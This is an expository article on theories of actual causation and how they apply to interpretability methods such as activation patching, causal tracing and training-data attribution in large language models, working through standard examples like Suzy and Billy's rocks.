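# Actual causation and the attribution of model behaviour to components and training data

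## What it means to say that part of a model caused its answer

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as the striking of a match and the fire it started. It differs from a general causal tendency, such as that of matches to start fires. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over when actual causation holds, since blame usually presupposes it. Researchers who study large language models now make claims of this kind when they say that one small part of a model, or one set of the documents it learned from, caused it to give a certain answer. They usually support the claim by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the answer changes. How much such an experiment establishes depends partly on how these models work and partly on which of several meanings the word "caused" has.

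### From prompt to answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for non-experts and gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. A head's output at one token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Each head and perceptron adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, instead of passing it directly to other components, and every later layer takes that sum as its input.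 After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, from which the software picks a token. For a longer reply, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

In most experiments on what caused a model's answer, the "answer" is a single token such as "Paris". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for one answer minus its score for a competing one. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature (a pattern in the network's internal values that seems to represent a concept). Its activation is the value it takes on a given input.

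What each head and perceptron computes depends on the model's weights, which start out random. Training software feeds the model small batches of examples, measures how badly it predicts each one (the loss), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on tracing predictions back to training data, write the simplest version of this step in a form that amounts to:

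new weights = old weights − learning rate × sum over the batch of (importance of example × gradient of its loss)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An example's importance is 1 ordinarily and 0 if the experimenter leaves it out. Each training step starts from weights that all the earlier steps have changed, so no separate part of the finished model holds one document's contribution.

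### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. In a toy version of a transformer, let T be 1 if the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and 0 if it does not. Two attention heads have outputs A = 2T and B = T. The running sum is S = A + B, and the model answers "Paris" whenever S is above zero. When the prompt mentions the tower, S is 3 and the model answers "Paris".

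Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interventions on neural networks in this way. If an experimenter sets A to zero, then B still equals 1, S falls from 3 to 1, and the model still answers "Paris".

Real networks suit this treatment unusually well. Their equations are known because they are the program that runs the model. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of research on model internals, that a network's computation graph is its full causal graph. An experimenter can read every variable and set any of them to any value, which Geiger and colleagues contrast with weather, brains and economies. The forward pass, meaning one run from prompt to scores, is also deterministic, so the same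 prompt and weights give the same scores. Chance can enter when the software picks a token, but the experimenter can remove it by always taking the top-scoring one. The experimenter can therefore replay a particular event exactly, with a single thing changed, which a doctor or an accident investigator can never do.

Even with access to a model's internals, we still have to pick out the few variables that deserve mention as causes. Geiger and colleagues observe that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, but that these facts are of little use because they consist of enormous tables of numbers.

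### The but-for test and activation patching

Under the but-for test, C counts as a cause of E only if E would not have happened without C. Mueller and colleagues trace the methods of their field to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version: E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. In the toy model, the mention of the tower passes this test. Neither head passes, because each is enough for "Paris" without the other, even though the two together produced the answer and no other head took part. Philosophers went beyond the test because of cases like this. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes theories of actual causation as extensions of the test that cover overdetermination, where two causes act at once and each would have been enough alone, and preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup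 from doing so.

Activation patching applies the but-for test to activations inside the network. Lincroft and colleagues explain it as three runs. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", yields "Paris", and the experimenter records the activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. In their demonstration, copying the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" into a Colosseum prompt changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

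That result shows that the copied state was enough, in that setting, to produce "Paris". It doesn't show whether the original Eiffel Tower prompt would have failed to produce "Paris" without that state. Testing this requires putting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run. Researchers call this noising, because it puts altered activations into a normal run, and they call the first direction denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two measure different quantities, so a report that gives only one leaves the other question unanswered. The substitute value also matters, because a zero, an average and another prompt's activation each define "without it" differently.

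### One answer or many

The claim "This head caused the model to say 'Paris' just now" is about one event, while "This head matters when the model recalls where landmarks are" is about general behaviour. Patching can provide evidence about both, but published scores are mostly averages over many prompts, which can hide the difference between the two claims.

Suppose that the logit difference is +4 on the normal prompts, so that the right answer wins comfortably, and −2 on the altered ones, where the competitor wins. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that moves the result all the way from +4 to −2 scores 1. Here are two heads, each tested by noising on the same ten prompts:

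| | Logit difference after the patch, prompts 1–5 | Logit difference after the patch, prompts 6–10 | Average score | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Head Y | −2 | +4 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 |

Patching head X moves the result halfway from +4 to −2 on all ten prompts, which shrinks the right answer's lead to +1, but the right answer still wins. Patching head Y moves the result all the way to −2 on five prompts and has no effect on the other five. Both heads have an average effect of 0.5, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them, but by the but-for test X caused none of the ten answers and Y caused five.

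The averaging is routine. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for instance, scores a head by the change in the probability of the right word on each prompt, averaged over prompts and then over datasets. There is also good evidence that real models are sometimes closer to head Y than to head X. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant they searched for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the task, and then tested it on the other variants. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits worked on each other's variants. In another 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits worked on the other's variant, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other, so these pairs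 are not necessarily wholly separate mechanisms. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on that question, but 27% when the question concerned the eighth object.

They also deliberately mixed two tasks, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. The usual procedure found a single circuit that did well on both, although the circuit for arithmetic alone was useless for the box task. The high score on the mixture did not show that two mechanisms were involved.

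### Cheaper estimates, and causes in the training data

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, so a large model needs many runs. Attribution scores estimate the results of those runs. Each score is the slope of the output measure with respect to an activation, multiplied by the distance from that activation to its substitute value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that one such method scores every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass, but loses some precision. These estimates are exact only if the output measure changes linearly with the activation. In the toy model, the method correctly predicts that removing A lowers the sum by 2, but it cannot show that the answer stays the same, because the answer depends on a threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly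 presents these scores as a quick way to find candidates for exact patching.

Training-data attribution concerns what a model would have done if it had learned from different data. The most direct method is to measure the leave-one-out effect by removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the results. For a large model, this takes more compute than most researchers have, so they mostly rely on influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that any such score depends on which behaviour is measured, how the example is changed and what training process follows the change. Different choices can lead to different rankings of the same examples, even when the computation is exact. Researchers can also attribute behaviour to a whole stage of training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) compares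 the model with one that skips the stage and resumes training from the last copy saved before it.

The advantage of exact replay mostly disappears for training data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models, because chance affects the starting weights and the order of the data. As Ilyas and Engstrom point out, most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, so they don't establish anything definite about the model that actually misbehaved. Their remedy is to fix the starting weights and the data order, so that the question is again about one particular model. This works for someone who controls the training run and kept a record of it.

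### Effect, actual cause, responsibility

Reports on model behaviour often conflate three statements that need different evidence. The weakest is that a component or a document has an effect, meaning that changing it shifts some measured quantity. Head A in the toy model has an effect, since the sum drops from 3 to 1 without it. A stronger statement is that it was an actual cause of this answer on this occasion. Head A fails the but-for test, but many people would dispute that result, and settling the matter requires a theory of actual causation. Calling something responsible adds that it is answerable for the outcome. Fire inspectors don't hold oxygen responsible for house fires, although it is a cause of every one.

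The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Mueller and colleagues describe current work as a search for the components that "are responsible for some behavior", by which they mean causal influence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that patching attributes "causal responsibility". This usage is harmless among specialists, but less so in *Under the Influence* (2026), which connects the question of which training examples are "responsible" to applications such as credit and compensation for the owners of the data. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests whether certain layers are "causally responsible" for a change in format, using ten coding queries per model. A model passes if patching those layers shifts the share of code-like lines in its output by at least 0.01 more than patching control layers does. Passing is evidence of an effect, but the effect may be small.

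Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such mismatches are widespread. They sort claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, for example that one can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The middle rung holds interventions, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. The top rung holds counterfactuals about a single case, such as what would have made the model refuse a request it granted. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. On their account, a patching result shows that an intervention changes behaviour under the tested conditions, not that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models*, by contrast, credits patching with "definitive causal claims".

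Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung of the language, to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. The language was on a higher rung in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47% if one doesn't count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as overstatement. Language models rated the claims, and their agreement with one another was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the result as a sign that the underlying findings are unreliable. It justifies little more than the conclusion that roughly half of the claims invite a stronger reading than their evidence supports. The coding guide treats "is responsible for" as a strong causal claim, placing it on the top rung with "encodes" and "computes",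 but even a secure counterfactual does not make a component answerable for anything.

They seem too strict in holding that ordinary patching cannot reach the top rung because a counterfactual also requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For raw activations, the network is that model. The prompt and the weights determine the whole forward pass, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced gives the counterfactual directly. Their requirement is more justified when a claim concerns something that does not appear in the network's equations, such as honesty or a disposition to refuse. It is also more justified when an experimenter uses an average over a thousand prompts to explain a single answer.

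## How theories of actual causation decide the standard examples

In the toy transformer, neither head passes the but-for test, although the two together produced "Paris". Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over such cases for decades, mostly by turning short stories into equations. Three stories are enough to show where the main theories disagree. In the equations, each variable is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it does not.

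| Story | Equations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Hers hits first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, his would have done so. | SH = ST; BH = BT and not SH; BS = SH or BH | ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0, BS = 1 |
| Two fires reach a house, and each is enough to burn it down. | H = F1 or F2 | F1 = 1, F2 = 1, H = 1 |
| A switch sends current through a left or a right circuit. A light comes on if either circuit is live. | L = S; R = not S; Y = L or R | S = 1, L = 1, R = 0, Y = 1 |

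ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their hits, and BS for the bottle shattering. The rock-throwing example is a case of preemption, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can. The example with the fires is a case of overdetermination. In the switch example, the switch only changes the route to an outcome that would have happened either way.

Most writers on these examples say that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not, that each fire was a cause, and that the switch's position was not a cause of the light coming on. Under the but-for test, none of these events is a cause, since the outcome would have occurred without any one of them. The test is right about Billy's throw and the switch but wrong about Suzy's throw and the fires. A better theory has to count Suzy's throw and the fires as causes without counting the switch, which is difficult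 because all three examples include a second route to the outcome.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built an account out of repeated but-for tests. If an event e would not have occurred but for an event c, then e causally depends on c, and c is a cause of e. Even without this direct dependence, c is a cause of e if a chain of events leads from c to e and each event in the chain causally depends on the one before it.

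*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses an example from Christopher Hitchcock that shows how the chain helps. A trainee assassin shoots the victim. If the trainee had lost his nerve, his supervisor would have shot the victim instead, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot. But the trainee's bullet depends on his shot, and the death depends on the bullet. If the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the supervisor would still have held back because the trainee had fired, and the victim would have lived.

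This argument works only if we don't reason backwards from "no bullet" to "no shot". Lewis defends this restriction by comparing possible worlds. On his account, a counterfactual is true if some world where both its parts are true is closer to the actual world than any world where the first is true and the second false. He counts a world where the shot produces no bullet as closer than one with a different past. Structural causal models also rule out backward reasoning, because an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

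Lewis's account gives the wrong answer for the rocks. Nothing stops Billy's rock until Suzy's hits the bottle, so if her rock doesn't hit (SH = 0), his does (BH = 1) and the bottle shatters anyway. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on any event between Suzy's throw and the shattering itself, and no chain of dependence connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about preemption later led Lewis to a fairly radical revision. There is also no chain from either fire to the burnt house, but Lewis had declined to use such cases as tests because, he wrote in a footnote, he lacked "firm naive opinions about them".

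With the switch, the account errs in the other direction, counting the switch as a cause of the light. L depends on S, and the light depends on L, because removing L while the switch stays where it is leaves both circuits dead. This gives a chain of dependence from switch to light. The equations are the same as in the assassin story, with the trainee's shot as S, his bullet as L, the supervisor's shot as R and the death as Y. Any theory that uses only the equations must therefore treat the trainee and the switch alike.

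### Halpern's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Let X stand for one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
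- **AC2.** There is a contingency set W of other variables, possibly empty, and some different setting x′ of X, such that the outcome does not occur when X is x′ and every variable in W keeps its actual value.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If the contingency set W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. The definition can differ from the but-for test when W contains variables. For Suzy's throw, AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle shattered. AC2 holds with BH in W. Billy's rock did not hit, so BH stays at 0, and setting ST to 0 makes SH 0 and the bottle survives. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable here because the bottle doesn't survive if nothing changes. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause.

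Billy's throw satisfies AC1 but not AC2. Suzy's rock would shatter the bottle even if Billy didn't throw, and holding any other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. His throw isn't part of a larger cause either. A set containing both throws would satisfy AC2, but AC3 rules it out because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 by itself.

Either fire alone also fails AC2. The only other variable that could go into the contingency set is the other fire, and with that fire held at its actual value of 1, the house still burns. Changing both fires saves the house, but changing only one does not. The pair therefore satisfies all three conditions as one joint cause, of which each fire is a part. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The definition still distinguishes this case from one in which the house needs both fires to burn, where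 each fire is a cause by itself. In the toy transformer, the two heads are likewise one joint cause of "Paris" if the alternative value for each is zero.

The 2001 and 2005 versions counted each fire as a separate cause because they let variables in the contingency set take values they did not actually have, so the other fire could be treated as absent. This caused a problem in another example. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counted A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version added a condition to block this result, and the 2015 version required variables in the contingency set to keep their actual values.

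The switch remains a problem because it still counts as a cause. If we put R in the contingency set at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, then L is 0 and the light is off, so all three conditions hold. This situation is odd, because the switch is set to the right but there is no current on the right. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone do not settle what causes what, and proposed adding information about what is normal. That would let us dismiss the odd situation, but deciding what is normal requires a further judgement that the equations do not supply.

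### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an older alternative, in which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without this one. Lewis had dismissed a similar approach because it seemed unable to tell causes from effects or from preempted backups. Beckers argues that structural equations remove much of the difficulty because they run in only one direction, as Wright's causal laws do. Wright is sceptical of attempts to base accounts of causation on such equations.

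In Beckers's version of NESS, a set of values is sufficient for E if E's equation yields E whatever values the other variables take. C is a direct NESS-cause of E if it belongs to a set of actual values that is sufficient for E but would not be sufficient without C. C is a NESS-cause of E if a chain of direct NESS-causes links C to E.

NESS counts Suzy's throw as a cause because it is sufficient for her hit, which is sufficient for the shattering. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it could contribute only through his hit, BH, which is 0, and Suzy's hit is sufficient for that value without his throw. Each fire is sufficient by itself, so each is a separate cause and no joint cause is needed. But NESS also counts the switch as a cause of the light whichever way it points. The switch is sufficient for L, which is sufficient for the light, and if it had pointed the other way, it would have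 qualified through R.

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that, as Beckers now shows, amounts to NESS with an extra clause requiring that some alternative value of the candidate not be a NESS-cause of the same outcome. Under this definition the switch is not a cause and the fires still are, but Suzy's throw is also excluded. If she had not thrown, that would have led to her rock not hitting, which together with Billy's throw would have led to his rock hitting and the bottle shattering. Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) instead requires that the alternative value not be a NESS-cause along the route that the actual value took, or any part of it. Suzy's throw is a cause again because Billy's hit is not on its route, and so is the switch, because the right circuit is not on the left circuit's route.

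Neither A nor B is a CNESS-cause of "Paris" in the toy model. A = 0 together with B = 1 is a sufficient set for a sum of 1, which is in turn sufficient for "Paris", so the alternative value of A leads to the same answer along the same route. The same reasoning applies to B. This matters for transformers because their components add to a running sum. Halpern raises an equivalent case, in which a machine adds two votes and a measure passes if the total is at least one, but his definition still treats the two votes as a joint cause.

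### Dependence, production and a definition from 2026

*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) attributes these conflicts to a distinction the philosopher Ned Hall drew in 2004 between dependence and production. An effect depends on a cause if it would have been different had the cause been different. A cause produces an effect if its influence passed to the effect through a series of intermediates. Hall argued that these are separate concepts and that an adequate theory needs both.

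Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it. The same is true of each fire. In the case of the switch, Lee and Bareinboim see dependence only under a contingency, with R held at 0, and no production, because the switch merely selects a circuit. That description is more contestable, since S = 1 does begin a series of events that ends with the light on. Their formal definition handles the point by asking whether the other position could have done the same. For a single variable X = x and an outcome Y = y that both occurred, it requires an alternative value x′ and a contingency set W, possibly empty, such that:

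- **C1, dependence.** Setting X to x′ and the variables in W to chosen values changes the outcome, and no smaller part of this combined change would do so.
- **C2, production.** Some path of equations runs from X to Y, outside W, on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of Y = y.
- **C3, asymmetry.** In the model where X is fixed at x′, that alternative value does not satisfy C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

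The variables in W may take values they did not actually have, as in Halpern's earlier versions, but W may contain only variables that would keep their actual values if X alone changed. As printed, C2 also requires each intermediate to pass with the same contingency set as X. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm and worked examples allow each intermediate its own set, and their verdicts depend on that reading.

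Suzy's throw (ST) is a cause of the bottle breaking, and Billy's throw (BT) is not. When Suzy doesn't throw, every other variable except BT changes, so BT is the only candidate for W. The bottle survives if both ST and BT are set to 0, but not if only one is. Suzy's hit also changes from 1 to 0 and passes the same tests. For C3, the relevant world is the one where she doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Making her throw in that world can't save the bottle, whatever Billy does, so her not throwing fails C1 there. Billy's throw fails C2 because its only path to the bottle runs through his hit (BH), which was 0 and stays at 0.

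Each fire is a cause by itself, because removing it would leave the other fire unchanged, so we can treat the other fire as absent. The switch is not a cause, because flipping it changes both L and R, which leaves no variables for W. With W empty, the light stays on when the switch is flipped, so C1 fails.

In the table, the verdicts for the but-for test, Lewis and Wright follow from the equations above, and the others agree with Lee and Bareinboim's published comparison.

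| Theory | Suzy's throw | Each fire | The switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no |
| Lewis, 1973 | no | no | yes |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | yes | yes | yes |
| Halpern, 2015 | yes | only jointly | yes |
| Wright's NESS test | yes | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | no | yes | no |
| Beckers, CNESS | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | yes | yes | no |
| *Usual judgement* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

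Only the last definition matches the usual judgement in every column. It deserves limited credit for this, because its designers already knew these examples. "Production" also has a weaker meaning here than the word suggests. If a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target, the pilot's action satisfies C2 even though nothing passes from the fighter to the target. This is because the equations link the action to the target's destruction through the interceptor's absence.

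### One story, several models

Whether Suzy's throw counts as a cause depends on whether the model has variables for the two hits. Lee and Bareinboim consider a coarser model that leaves them out. Let X be Suzy's throw, B Billy's, and Y the shattering, with Y = X or (B and not X). If Billy's throw is a fixed background condition, this reduces to Y = X or not X, which is also the equation for the switch example without variables for its two circuits. Any definition under which the switch is not a cause must then give the same result for Suzy's throw. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that distinguishing preemption from switching depends on the model rather than the definition, and that the model needs intermediate variables that trace how the outcome came about.

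That is correct, but if B stays in the coarse model as a variable, the equation is logically equivalent to Y = X or B. This equation also describes the two fires, so both throwers are causes. The same two throws can therefore yield no cause, two causes or only Suzy, depending on which variables the modeller includes.

The verdict on the switch also changes with the choice of variables. Suppose the model gains a variable Q for whether the right circuit has power, so that the light is on if the switch points left, or if it points right and Q is 1. Setting both S and Q to 0 turns the light off, but neither change does so alone, and the switch now counts as a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition. If the model also has a matching variable for the left circuit, the switch is no longer a cause. Lee and Bareinboim analyse this last model, which they call a multiplexer, and condition C3 excludes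 the switch.

Intermediate variables do not make the trainee assassin a cause under the definition. His story already includes one, the bullet, but its equations are the same as those in the switch example. Lee and Bareinboim discuss the equivalent case, in which Billy sees Suzy throw and doesn't throw his own rock, and offer two remedies. One is to describe the outcome more finely, as "shattered by Suzy" instead of "shattered", so that it would not have occurred without her throw. The other follows a legal doctrine that a voluntary act breaks the causal chain, and so treats Billy's restraint as his own choice and holds it fixed. Only the first carries over to neural networks, because a backup component makes no choices.

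Hall called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model, and Halpern's own examples lend his complaint some support. In one, an engineer diverts a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks meet again further on. Diverting the train causes its arrival if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", but not if it has a single variable for the track taken. In another, lightning and a dropped match each suffice for a forest fire and form a joint cause. If the modeller adds a variable for "match without lightning" and lets the fire depend on that or on lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause and the match is no longer part of any cause.

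The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model allows. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, Halpern's definition makes her the only cause, because Bob would have survived had she done so. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, both women would have had to act differently to save Bob, and Jane becomes part of a joint cause. Jane does the same thing in both versions, and Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why her status should depend on what someone else might have done. Dyrkolbotn proposes that a theory should treat a possible cause as preempted only when independent evidence supports this.

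Halpern replies that the choice of variables expresses what the question is about. Someone who gives the mechanism of the fire its own variables cares how the fire came about, and should get a different answer from someone who asks only whether there was a fire. Lee and Bareinboim add that models make explicit the choices that other theories leave implicit, so people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better represents the situation. In their example, Alice and Bob both send a file to a file server. Only Alice is a cause if the outcome variable records whose file survived and the server keeps the first one, which is hers, but both are causes if the variable records only that some file appeared.

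Lee and Bareinboim also partly answer the worry about instability. Halpern proved that verdicts under the earlier definitions can alternate without end as a modeller adds variables, even if every counterfactual about the old variables stays the same. Lee and Bareinboim show that this cannot happen under their definition in Halpern's construction. They leave open whether adding variables preserves verdicts in general, but the switch example, with one powered circuit and then two, suggests that it does not.

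These replies are persuasive as a defence of asking precise questions. They are less reassuring when a verdict is used to assign blame, because an interested party could choose the variables. A neural network limits that freedom somewhat, since its equations are given and anyone can check a proposed model against them. But the researcher still decides whether a variable is a head, a layer or a feature, and which alternative values to allow. A claim that a component was an actual cause is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states these choices.

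### The cost of checking

Even with the model settled, applying a definition can take a lot of computation, because testing AC2 or C1 means determining whether some contingency set exists. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. A proposed contingency set is quick to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Joint causes require a further search to show that no smaller subset of the variables would suffice. Halpern's definition is still computationally easier to apply than its predecessors, which fall into harder complexity classes.

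The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads. Testing one head could involve up to 2<sup>143</sup> (about 10<sup>43</sup>) choices of which other heads to hold fixed, not counting perceptrons or finer features.

Lee and Bareinboim reduce the search by considering only variables that can influence the path under test. If the number of direct inputs to each variable and the length of the longest path stay fixed, the running time grows only with the square of the number of variables. They tested the method on random models of up to 20 two-valued variables, with a ten-second limit. With at most three inputs per variable, the median time at 20 variables was under a second, while their implementations of Halpern's definition, CNESS and the definition of Beckers and Vennekens exceeded the limit beyond about 12 variables. The advantage shrank as the number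 of inputs grew. This is a problem for transformers, where each component receives a sum of everything before it. Either the number of inputs or the length of the paths must grow with the network, and both appear in the exponent of the running time.

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute exactly every minimal cause of a neural network's prediction under Halpern's 2015 definition. The causes are features of the input, such as an applicant's income, not parts of the network. The network is a fixed function at the end of a causal model that a person supplies or another method learns. In their example, a network rates a loan applicant as high-risk. High expenses pass the but-for test. Negative cashflow counts as a cause only when the applicant's lack of unsecured exposure is held fixed, because changing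 the cashflow in their model would also change the exposure.

In an exhaustive search, each variable can belong to the candidate cause, belong to the contingency set or follow its own equation, so 28 variables give 3<sup>28</sup> combinations, about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Strobel and colleagues avoid checking most of them individually by calculating upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations. If the bounds show that the prediction cannot change anywhere in a group, the program discards the group. If they are inconclusive, it splits the group in two. The program finished every test with up to 28 variables within 180 seconds, but none with 34. Brute force finished no tests with more than 20. Network size, from 96 to 8,160 units, made little difference to the time because the search runs over the inputs, so this would not hold if the variables were attention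 heads.

The method also shows that a single prediction can have many causes. Strobel and colleagues applied it to a network that flags American households receiving food assistance for review of possible benefit errors. For the median flagged household, the prediction had 23 minimal causes. When they ignored the causal links between inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the model that included those links. The method does not determine which of the causes a caseworker should mention.

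*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) drops the exhaustive search. It starts with a bank that checks credit only for male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her credit would not have helped, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. Her gender was still a cause under Halpern's definition, because if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender would have prevented the rejection.

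Urbaniak and colleagues sample contingency sets at random and score a candidate by how much the outcome depends on it across the sample. They prove that, under stated conditions, the exact score is above zero if and only if the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In practice, a program can only estimate this score. If very few contingency sets reveal the dependence, finding one by sampling can take as much computation as a full search, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the sample missed them.

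## What to put in place of a removed activation

An experimenter who removes an activation has to replace it with another value, because the rest of the network can't run without one. Halpern's definition also requires an alternative value, x′, because it depends on what would have happened if the suspected cause had been set differently. An early and influential experiment on where language models store facts used random noise as the replacement.

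### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which internal states lead a model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to tokens.) The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about.
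3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter resets the state at one token and one layer to its clean value and lets the model continue.

If P is the probability of the right answer, then:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the perceptrons' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention up to 1.6. When Meng and colleagues also froze the perceptrons at their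 noisy values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped. They inferred that perceptrons in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising, so it shows that a clean state was enough to restore part of the answer, not that the state was necessary in the undamaged run. The noise also determines what the test can detect. A state that carried only "a landmark in the United States" might make "Seattle" more likely than it is with a garbled subject, but it would not distinguish the Space Needle from a tower in Chicago.

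### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used their result to choose where to edit the model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of the multilayer perceptron in one middle layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact, then used ROME at nine layers to insert a false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should succeed more at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13),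 and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

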